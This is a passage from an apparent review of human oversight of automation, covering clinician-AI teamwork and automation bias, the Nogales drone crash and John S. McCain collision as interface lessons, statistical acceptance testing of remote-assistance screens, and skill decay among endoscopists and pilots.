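In the example, the right-hand side is 0.027, so *w* has to be above 0.27. If the model improves to 99% and the clinician still spoils 3% of its right answers, the right-hand side becomes 0.0297, while the left-hand side cannot exceed 0.01. Even a clinician who caught every model error would then make the results worse. To break even with *w* at 0.45, the clinician could spoil no more than one right answer in 220. A clinician who improves one model's results may therefore worsen those of a more accurate model without working any differently.

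Like the simplest deferral rule, the formula gives all errors equal weight, so a hospital might reasonably accept lower overall accuracy to miss fewer cancers.

Chanda and colleagues published enough detail to calculate these probabilities for real physicians. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) also gives enough detail, drawing on seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one. The table shows the probabilities, calculated from the published counts, for the physicians who used CORA and for three of the seven studies. The AI in the last two rows was simulated.

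| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone (*a*) | Right when the model is right (*g*) | Right when the model is wrong (*w*) | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions, with CORA | 71% | 88% | 90% | 34% | 83% |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 95% | 42% | 80% |
| Bleeding potential on endoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 84% | 49% | 78% |
| Knee lesions on MRI | 76% | 80% | 80% | 66% | 77% |

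In every row, the clinicians did better with the model than without it, but they outperformed the model itself only for the colorectal lesions. Using CORA raised physicians' accuracy by 12 points, which was still five points below CORA's own accuracy.

The formula also shows that, although the physicians' overall accuracy rose after they saw CORA's answers, their accuracy on the questions that CORA got wrong fell from 52% to 34%. A hospital that uses a physician as a safeguard against the model's errors is relying on the physician's accuracy on those questions.

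### When the pair beats both

Campagner and colleagues use "synergy" to mean that a clinician and a model do better together than either does alone. They prove that, if the clinician never departs from an answer on which both agree, synergy requires the clinician to overrule the model correctly more often than mistakenly, and to switch to the model's answer correctly more often than mistakenly. With the colorectal lesions, endoscopists overruled the model correctly 954 times and mistakenly 251 times. They switched to its answer correctly 827 times and mistakenly 540 times.

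Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies. Where it failed, the model was always more accurate than the clinicians, and Campagner and colleagues suspect a "dominance trap" in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts point somewhere else. The radiologists reading knee scans kept a right answer against wrong advice in 202 of 223 cases, or 91%, so the model was hardly discouraging them. They also kept a wrong answer against right advice in 238 of 284 cases, or 84%. In the other three failures, clinicians who were wrong rejected right advice 59% to 66% of the time. They were mostly under-relying on a model that was better than they were. (One of the three successes had a similar rate of rejection, but there the clinicians were more accurate than the model to begin with.)

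Broader syntheses find the same pattern outside medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the meta-analysis's results as Hedges' *g*, a difference in standard deviations (unrelated to the *g* above). People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. The pair beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

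*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to hope that the shortfall was disappearing. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI, with an almost completely different set of studies. They report that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

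This second figure is less secure than the first. It comes from the 54 of 451 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding and reading the papers, and humans checked little of it. The studies also measured different outcomes, from speed to creative quality, so the average is weak evidence about any particular clinic. Still, Vaccaro and colleagues have now found a shortfall with two generations of AI, and the clinical evidence is consistent with this. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians access to GPT-4 and found no significant improvement over conventional resources, though GPT-4 did very well alone.

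Many clinical studies do not compare clinicians using AI with the AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies in which clinicians detected 66% of cancers without AI and 79% with it, and cleared 82% of healthy patients without AI and 87% with it. However, it reports that the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Because it only compares clinicians with and without AI, it cannot show whether clinicians using AI were more accurate than the AI alone.

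A clinician and a model together are most likely to outperform either alone when the clinician is at least as good as the model, or knows something the model doesn't, such as the clinical history in Agarwal's experiment. When the model is clearly better, giving the clinician the final say on every case usually makes average performance worse than the model's alone. This applies only to averages on cases like those in the studies, so a hospital can't rely on it for a new scanner or an unusual group of patients, where the model may be much worse than its record and the clinician's *w* matters most.

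### Overridden alerts

Hospital software also interrupts clinicians with unrequested warnings. A sepsis system warns that a patient may be developing a dangerous reaction to infection, and a prescribing system warns that a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes. Clinicians can dismiss, or override, these warnings, and a high override rate looks like widespread under-reliance.

The rate at which clinicians override a system's alerts does not show how well they check them. Suppose, as an illustration with assumed figures, that 20 of 1,000 hospital patients are developing sepsis, and that the system flags 16 of them and 10% of the other patients. The staff receive 114 alerts, of which 98 are false. A clinician who judged every alert correctly would override 86% of them, but one who overrode 86% at random would dismiss about 14 of the 16 real alerts. A hospital has to review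 individual overrides and what happened to the patients to find out which kind of clinician it has.

Checking 98 false alerts thoroughly would take time from other patients, so the second clinician is not necessarily lazy. Another weakness of prescribing alerts is that they arrive after the doctor has decided what to prescribe. An alert may also warn about two drugs that the doctor knows the patient has taken together for years without trouble. Software that could check this history could interrupt less often.

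A missing alert can also mislead staff. In the example, the system gives no warning about four patients with sepsis. If staff assume that patients without alerts are well, those four may be worse off than they would be on a ward without the system. Override records will not reveal the problem, because there was no alert to override.

### Testing the remedies

The most popular remedy for automation bias is to have clinicians record their own reading before they see the program's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this on 70 US physicians using written cases and a customized version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they answered before seeing it, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly better than either group that used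 it.

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, since the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the physicians who saw the AI first did significantly better, by about nine points. This result counts against having physicians answer first, but the trial was not designed to test whether answering first protects them against wrong advice, which is the reason for recommending it. Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors, and with an AI this accurate, anything that moves physicians closer to its answers will tend to raise their scores.

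The AI was supposed to analyze each case independently, but when the physician answered first, it had already received the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its list then included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Such agreement is not independent confirmation of the physician's diagnoses. A simple remedy is for the software to produce its analysis before it receives the physician's.

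Explanations of an AI's reasoning have not reliably helped clinicians catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2023 randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from a deliberately and systematically biased AI. The bias lowered their accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. *AI Consilium* also cites a study in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the suggested diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

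*AutoAnalysis*, by contrast, found that AI helped people more in experiments where it explained its advice. Both results make sense if explanations make any advice more persuasive, whether it is right or wrong. This would improve average performance when the AI is usually right, but do more damage in the cases where it is wrong. CORA's citations had this effect. An explanation is a useful safeguard only if it is less convincing when the advice is wrong, but a fluent language model can write a convincing case for almost anything.

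Showing the AI's uncertainty is a more promising idea. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the AI reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Probabilities alone may not be enough, because the radiologists in Agarwal's study saw them and did worse when the AI was uncertain.

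In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, and a numeric rating and traffic light for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

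This is the best evidence here for any remedy, but the use of planted errors may make the remedy look more effective than it is. Three independent models have a good chance of recognizing a mistake that a researcher has inserted. They may be much worse at recognizing one that ChatGPT makes by itself, if they learned from similar text and tend to make the same mistakes. The traffic light would then show green for a wrong answer, giving the physician one more reason to accept it. The obvious next trial would use the model's natural errors.

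Training alone is not enough, since the physicians in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of it and the flawed recommendations still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

A hospital can also divide the work between clinicians and the program, instead of asking a clinician to weigh the program's output on every case. Agarwal's calculations support this, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better together in experiments where they handled different parts of a task. That finding is a correlation across very different experiments. Dividing the work also brings back the problem of deciding which cases a person should see. But a radiologist who reads a case without seeing the program's output, as in ScreenTrustCAD, cannot be swayed by it.

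## What the interface must show and how it is tested

Remote operators can't correct an error that their interface doesn't show. A drone pilot on the ground has no independent view of the aircraft, and a remote assistant sees only as much of a street as the vehicle's cameras send. A radiologist, by contrast, can read a mammogram without seeing the program's output.

### What an operator must know to act

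Working through the steps of an intervention, from noticing a problem to acting on it, gives six things the operator needs to know.

| What the operator must know | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Who is in control | Two people steer, or nobody does |
| What the machine perceives and intends | The operator learns of an error only when the machine acts on it |
| How sure the machine is | The operator checks the wrong things |
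| What the machine is asking, and what it will do with the answer | The operator answers a different question, as may have happened with the Austin school bus |
| How long remains | The operator studies the scene when it is time to brake |
| Whether a command took effect | The operator waits for something that will never happen |

Showing all six equally prominently would make a bad interface. A level 3 driver with ten seconds to take over needs to know that a takeover is required, and has no time to read a confidence estimate for the lane markings. An assistant helping a stationary car can use much more detail.

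Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, adds that the interface should suggest what the operator could do and make each intervention easy to start, finish and undo. In one of his examples, a car that is parking itself is about to roll onto the soil around a tree. The driver could pause it, park by hand, or tell it to change direction sooner. Herrmann argues that the driver also needs to know whether the car cannot recognize such ground or has a dirty camera.

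He defines an intervention as temporary, so the automation resumes afterwards, and the user must be able to tell that it has. Otherwise the result is mode confusion. Two accidents investigated by the NTSB show how this can happen when control moves between two staffed stations.

### Nogales: one lever, two functions

On April 25, 2006, a Predator B drone operated by US Customs and Border Protection crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, injuring nobody. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes a ground station with two nearly identical consoles, one for flying the drone and one for its camera. Each had a "condition lever" whose function depended on whether that console was controlling the drone's flight or its camera.

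| Lever position | On the console flying the drone | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

When the pilot's console froze, he switched control to the camera console, as the system allowed. The lever on that console normally stayed in the middle. Under the checklist for a frozen console, he should have pushed it forward before switching, but he did not consult the checklist. Switching with the lever in the middle cut off the engine's fuel.

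The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The main display on his new console was not showing engine data, which a camera operator does not use. A lower display normally showed engine faults, but it mixed them with other highlighted warnings in no order of importance, and every fault set off the same tone. The pilot also could not tell whether the second console had frozen too.

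It had not, and the NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly diagnosed the failure. Instead, he sent the drone onto the route it was programmed to fly by itself if it lost its data link. With the engine off, the drone descended until it was too low for the ground station to reach, and it could not restart the engine by itself.

The NTSB blamed the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the room. But in July 2004 the engine of a very similar Coast Guard drone had stopped in the same way after its crew switched positions, though that crew managed to restart it. Nearly two years later, a checklist was still the main protection against this design problem.

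### The John S. McCain: steering that was never lost

On August 21, 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed 10 sailors and injured 48, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

The destroyer had a touchscreen control system, and its crew could steer from five stations. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for ProPublica, report that the system had raised alerts 63 times that month, mostly about steering. Many were false alarms. The captain had stopped trusting the automated functions, so about 45 minutes before the collision he ordered the crew to use a backup manual mode.

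In the normal mode, steering moved between stations only after sailors at both had pressed a button. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018) explains that in backup manual mode, sailors at any station could take control without confirmation from the station that had it. This was meant to let sailors elsewhere steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

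The captain then saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed. He told a second sailor, at a neighboring station called the lee helm, to take over the throttles. At 5:20:39 a.m., during this change, steering control also moved to the lee helm. The helmsman turned his wheel, nothing happened, and he reported that the ship had lost steering.

The steering worked throughout, but neither sailor realized that the lee helm was controlling it. Both screens showed which station was in control, in a small box of green text barely larger than ordinary word-processor type.

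The Diplomat (2017) explains why the ship began to turn. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right against the current. When control moved to another console, the rudder went to the center, and the current pushed the ship left. Sailors were supposed to match the rudder setting on their consoles to prevent such jumps, but that precaution is of little use when nobody knows that control is being transferred.

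The crew moved the throttles to the lee helm one at a time, which left them uncoupled, so when the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the sailor there slowed only the left propeller and made the turn worse. Professional Mariner gives the resulting speeds as 44 rpm on the left and 87 on the right. The captain recalled staring at an indicator that showed the rudders at zero while the ship swung left.

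A large red button would have returned the steering to the helm, but the crew thought it sent control to the stern, and nobody pressed it. A team at the stern briefly took over and put the rudder hard left. The ships collided 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's report.

The touchscreen design made the crew's errors more likely, according to the NTSB findings reprinted in PassageMaker, but it was not the only factor. The crew on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous day, and the sailor at the lee helm had not slept that night. The NTSB put the Navy's poor oversight first among the causes because it had led to inadequate training and procedures.

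It is also uncertain how steering control moved to the lee helm. The three sailors nearest the controls all denied transferring it. The NTSB found no malfunction and concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken control by accident.

### Rules for moving control

In both accidents, a station took control with settings that did not match what the machine was doing. People were supposed to match them by hand, but the machine can do this more reliably. One proposal after Nogales was to block a transfer while the levers were in different positions. The NTSB could not establish whether the change worked, because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the details. The station taking control can also start from the machine's current settings, which process engineers call bumpless transfer. This is easy on a touchscreen, but a physical lever stays where it was left unless a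 motor moves it.

When the first console has failed and the second is the only one left, blocking a transfer leaves the pilot without a usable console. The display should then show which lever is in the wrong position, so the pilot does not have to search for it.

The person receiving control should have to accept it, so that nobody takes on a job without knowing it. The McCain collision shows that this isn't enough, because the receiving station probably took the steering unilaterally. The station giving up control should normally have to release it too. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* notes that backup manual mode removed this safeguard, and that the mode was commonly used on similar ships.

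A warship still needs a way to take control without permission. That should be a separate, deliberate action rather than a side effect of a mode that captains choose for other reasons. It should also trigger an alert at the station that loses control. In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the NTSB asked the Navy to use the computer-assisted modes except in emergencies. This would restore the safeguard, but the McCain's captain had lost trust in the system because of false alarms. Miller and colleagues report that he and two other captains also thought its automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. The Navy would therefore also have to fix the alarms and simplify the system.

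Every station should also show at a glance who controls each function. On the McCain, one station for a time controlled the steering and the left throttle while the other controlled the right throttle, so a single label for the whole ship would not have been enough. A message that the wheel was disconnected, shown when the helmsman turned it, might have helped most, because he was looking for a fault and would have learned at once that there wasn't one.

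### Sound, vibration and light

A visual signal can carry a lot of detail, but only to someone who is looking at it. Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, though they may not be able to tell which machine or fault it refers to. Vibration through a seat or wheel reaches one person without disturbing the others, but only if that person is touching the seat or wheel.

Combining these channels usually works better than relying on one. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) summarizes two experiments that compared takeover requests using every combination of sound, light and vibration. In one, urgent requests through several channels produced faster takeovers, and purely visual requests produced worse ones. In the other, overall performance was best with all three channels and worst with visual requests alone. This agrees with the finding from the 129 takeover studies that drivers respond sooner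 when a request includes sound.

Pandey also cites an experiment in which drivers found warnings that used more channels both more urgent and more annoying. A designer should therefore reserve the full combination for signals that need immediate action. A low fuel reading might need only a light, while an engine failure should have its own sound and move to the top of the display. The Predator's single tone gave the pilot no new information because he already knew something was wrong.

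Pandey's experiment used vibration to keep people informed before any request came. Participants played the game Fruit Ninja in a simulated self-driving car, and some felt vibration patterns that described the road and traffic. Those participants answered more questions about the situation correctly and looked up less often than the others, and played about equally well.

Looking up less often has benefits, but it also makes a driver less likely to see a hazard that the car has missed. The vibrations can't signal such a hazard because they convey only what the car has detected. They suit a car that can stop safely by itself much better than one that depends on its driver to catch its mistakes.

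Process plants also limit how many alarms one person receives. Two widely used guides, EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2, treat a long-term average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable and about two as the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. The guides recommend giving only about 5% of alarms the highest priority.

These limits do not apply directly to remote assistance. An agent who answers a request every 30 seconds receives 20 in ten minutes, which is twice the flood threshold. But each request is a short, separate task, whereas a plant alarm may be one symptom of a fault that takes an hour to diagnose.

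A low alarm rate doesn't show that the alarms are useful. The McCain's 63 alerts in three weeks come to about three a day, far below the plant limits, but so many were false that the captain gave up a safeguard to avoid the system that produced them. Developers should count both the total number of alarms and the number that lead to a necessary action.

### Sharing the steering wheel

In traded control, only one party steers at any moment, and a transfer can go wrong because control moves all at once. Some designers therefore want people and automation to steer together. In haptic shared control, the automation turns the wheel with a gentle force that the driver can feel and push against.

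George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared the two in a driving simulator with 24 people from a Dutch university. The car traveled at a fixed 50 km/h and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to correct it. In the traded mode, a light turn of the wheel gave the driver full control. Control began to return to the automation once the driver had applied almost no force for a second.

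With shared control, drivers responded sooner, used less peak force, and kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist. The difference in response time was large, at 1.33 standard deviations, but a response was identified by different indicators in the two modes, so some of the difference may come from the measurement. Minimum time to collision is better evidence because it had the same definition in both modes, but it differed by only about a third of a standard deviation.

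George and colleagues call the results preliminary. Their traded mode had no takeover request or audible warning, so it was a weak comparison. The experiment supports keeping drivers physically involved when a car may fail without warning, but it doesn't show that shared steering works better than a well-designed transfer of control. It also has little bearing on level 3 cars, where the driver may be holding a phone with both hands.

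When drivers shared the steering with a car, some disliked forces that opposed what they wanted to do, and one felt less responsible after the car seemed to force a move. A smooth interface can also make a machine seem more capable than it is. Drivers felt that the car understood them better when its steering conflicted less with theirs, even though it followed a prerecorded path and could not adapt to them.

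### When showing the machine's reasoning helps

A transparent interface shows the operator what the machine is doing and why. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 articles and found that researchers use "transparency" for nearly the same purposes as "oversight". It notes that oversight also requires the power to intervene. Under one framework it describes, users should be able to ask why the system chose one action over another, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct it.

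These are sensible questions, but the review mostly collects design advice and does not establish that answering them helps people catch errors. Experiments outside the review have had mixed results.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Joseph Mercado and colleagues, 2016), people directed unmanned vehicles with help from a program that recommended plans. The program's first choice was wrong in three of eight missions because of information from outside the program, such as the commander's intentions. Showing more of the program's reasoning on the display improved people's performance without increasing their workload or slowing their responses.

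In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see how the model calculated each price were worse at correcting its large mistakes than those who saw only its estimate, apparently because they had too much to take in.

A plausible explanation is that seeing a system's reasoning helps when operators can compare it with something they already know. An operator who knows the commander's intentions can see that a plan ignores them, but the figures behind an apartment's valuation are hard to check without some idea of what it is worth. Some of the trials with clinicians suggest that explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing.

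For a remote assistant, this favors showing the camera image with the car's detected objects marked on it. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the missing mark makes the error obvious. A diagram of only the detected objects would leave the pedestrian out, and the street would look clear.

### Testing whether people can use it

Testing begins with a task analysis, which lists the steps in a job and what the person needs to see and do at each one. For the Predator, one step would be "push the second console's lever forward before switching". The analyst would ask what happens if the pilot skips this step and how the pilot would find out. The engine stops, and the main display does not show that it has, which would have been enough to reject the design before it was built.

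IEC 62366-1, the international standard for making medical devices usable, distinguishes two kinds of user test. Formative tests take place during design, often with rough prototypes, to find problems while they are easy to fix. A summative test uses the finished interface to gather evidence that people can use it safely in situations where a mistake could cause harm. The same approach works for cars and ships, although the standard doesn't cover them.

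The US Food and Drug Administration suggests including at least 15 people from each group of users in the final test of a medical device. If a problem affects one user in ten, the probability that at least one of the 15 runs into it is 1 − 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or about 79%. For a problem that affects one user in a hundred, the probability is only 14%, so a test of this size will usually miss it.

Simulators let researchers inject failures that would be too dangerous on the road or at sea. A Navy trainer could have moved the steering to the wrong station and timed how long a crew took to find it. But it is hard to surprise participants in a simulator. George and colleagues warned their drivers that the automation could cause collisions, and it then failed in all eight automated trials. A more realistic test would have long uneventful periods and one or two failures, but would take many more hours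 per result.

People can also do the right thing by luck, or the wrong thing despite understanding the situation. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests understanding directly. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens, and asks what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, then checks the answers against the simulator's records. On the McCain, asking which station had the steering would have exposed the problem immediately.

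Freezing the simulation to ask questions interrupts the task and partly tests memory. An operator who knows where to find a vehicle's speed may not memorize it, so a wrong answer about speed matters less than one about who is driving. Participants may also learn from the questions what to watch.

Operators use workload scales to rate how demanding a task felt. The most widely used scale, NASA-TLX, covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration, and how well people think they did. These ratings can show that operators are coping only by working extremely hard, but a low score may mean that the interface is easy or that the operator has stopped paying attention. Ratings are also a poor substitute for measuring performance. In George and colleagues' experiment, slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control.

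### An acceptance test for a remote-assistance screen

Suppose a robotaxi company has designed a new screen for its remote assistants. It shows live video, how old the picture is, who controls the car, and what the car will do after each possible answer. The assistant can choose "proceed", "wait" or "cannot tell". The numbers in this example are assumed.

Thirty assistants each handle 200 simulated requests over about 100 minutes. Proceeding would be dangerous in only eight of each assistant's requests, because people who met a hazard in half the scenes would be unrealistically alert. The company sets the pass criteria before anyone sees the results.

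| What happens in the trial | Number | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Proceeding would be dangerous | 240 | No more than one "proceed" |
| Proceeding would be safe | 5,640 | At least 95% "proceed", and 95% of answers within 15 seconds |
| The video freezes | 60 | No assistant answers "proceed" |
| The car does not receive the answer | 60 | Every assistant notices within 5 seconds |
| The simulator pauses for SAGAT questions | 120 | At least 114 correct answers about who controls the car |

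The second row is needed because an assistant who always answered "wait" would pass the test in the first. The company also compares workload ratings with those for the old screen, but sets no pass mark for them.

The limit of one dangerous answer comes from a calculation. If assistants wrongly answer "proceed" in a share *q* of *n* dangerous scenes, and the errors are independent, the probability of no more than one error is

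(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *n* × *q* × (1 − *q*)<sup>*n* − 1</sup>

With *q* = 0.02 and *n* = 240, this probability is about 0.046, so a screen with a 2% error rate would pass less than one time in twenty. Even a good screen, with an error rate of 0.5%, would fail about one time in three. The company could make the test fairer by using more scenes, but not by raising the limit after a failure.

Suppose assistants make three dangerous errors, all in scenes where a passing van hides a school bus's stop arm. The screen fails, because the criterion was no more than one error. The scenes should count even though someone will probably call them unfair, because vans do pass school buses. The designers might then make "cannot tell" more prominent or show the seconds before the van arrived.

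They then need new scenes and new assistants, because the first group has learned where the traps are. They also can't keep retesting until the screen passes, because a screen that stayed at a 2% error rate would have more than a one in three chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

The assistants' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a confusing scene will mislead many of them. If all 30 assistants saw the same eight dangerous scenes, the company would learn a lot about those eight and little about any others, so it should give each assistant different scenes from a large collection.

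Even a 2% error rate may be too high for a mistake this serious. Assistants would have to get through about 3,000 dangerous scenes without an error to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000. At eight scenes per session, that is 375 sessions. It would be more practical to require a second person's approval and test how often that person catches the first one's mistakes.

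## Keeping operators able to intervene

A company that tests its interface learns what its operators can do on the day of the test. To intervene a year later, operators still need to be able to do the task by hand, know how this particular machine fails, and be fit for work that day.

An operator can have the skill to intervene but lack attention, rest, or knowledge of what the system is doing. The safety driver in Tempe could drive and knew her route well, but she was watching television. The helmsman of the John S. McCain could steer, but he did not realize that another console had taken control of the steering, and the bridge crew was short of sleep. More practice at driving or steering would probably not have helped either of them.

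### The Polish colonoscopy study

Bainbridge expected manual skill to fade without use, but hardly anyone has measured this in clinicians who work with AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence in only one study, which was on colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

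In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used records from four Polish centers that installed polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. After installation, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those done on AI-off days in the three months after it. They left out each center's first 100 colonoscopies after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors averaged about 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

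| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After installation | Off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
| After installation | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centers, and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

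Besides the AI, the centers' workload also changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Doctors in a hurry may miss more, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking.

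The bottom row of the table adds to this suspicion. Trials usually find that AI raises detection, yet these doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, though that difference could be chance. Exposure to AI may have made the doctors worse at finding adenomas even when they were using it, or haste or a different mix of patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

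If the AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because doctors with 28 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would be a change of habit, which should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

The Hospitalist reports that Budzyń and Romańczyk first told the press that the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". Replying to letters in December 2025, they said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. In one of those letters, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who rely on AI to spot polyps may shift their attention to other tasks, such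 as exposing the whole bowel wall. This is possible, but the Polish data show no improvement in anything else.

### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published the closest thing to a replication, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, in June 2026. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

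The rate was 29.7% before AI and 30.0% after its removal. The confidence interval makes a lasting fall of much more than four points unlikely for the group as a whole. The six experienced doctors' rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, but a true fall to about 23% is still possible for them. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but they kept almost none of that gain once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

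The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the harm may be real but temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on the AI, which had not measurably helped them.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the Polish arrangement. It covered one center that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The decline in Poland is therefore a reason to measure unaided performance, but it is too uncertain to use as an estimate of how fast skill decays.

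### Which skills pilots lose

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested separate flying skills in 16 Boeing 747 pilots, using a simulator and varying how much automation they had. The pilots still read their instruments and handled the controls fairly well, although only two ever practiced with neither the autopilot nor the display that shows them how to steer.

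The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks. Without the automation, they made more serious mistakes in keeping track of their position, choosing the next navigation step and recognizing failed instruments. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying, so pilots who follow what the automation is doing may keep more of these skills.

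Casner and colleagues also describe a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained to proficiency and then did not fly for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognize abnormal situations deteriorated significantly.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found a greater decline in manual flying skills than Casner and colleagues did. They had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach manually, and long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Both results can be right because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, and a pilot's flying can become less precise long before errors get that large.

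If this pattern holds outside aviation, a driver will probably remember how to brake after months of automated driving. Remote assistants and radiologists would be at greater risk of losing their skills, because their work is mostly recognizing what is wrong.

### Practicing for failures

A simulator lets operators practice failures that they might otherwise meet once in a career. In the 129 takeover studies, drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. But both takeovers happened within the same experiment, so the comparison does not show whether drivers would still be faster months later. The four-month experiment suggests that operators should rehearse diagnosis and procedures more often than handling the controls. US rules for pilots reflect this difference. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still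 fly alone by sight, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

Operators also need to see the machine make errors. General warnings are a poor substitute. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed mistakes planted in ChatGPT's output, and some drivers on a test track hit an obstacle despite explicit instructions about the car's limits. Parasuraman's participants were far better at catching failures when the automation's reliability varied, but he measured this while the failures were still occurring, so his result does not show how long the benefit lasts after they stop. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues want doctors to learn about automation bias, but they found no study in their field on training people to work with AI.

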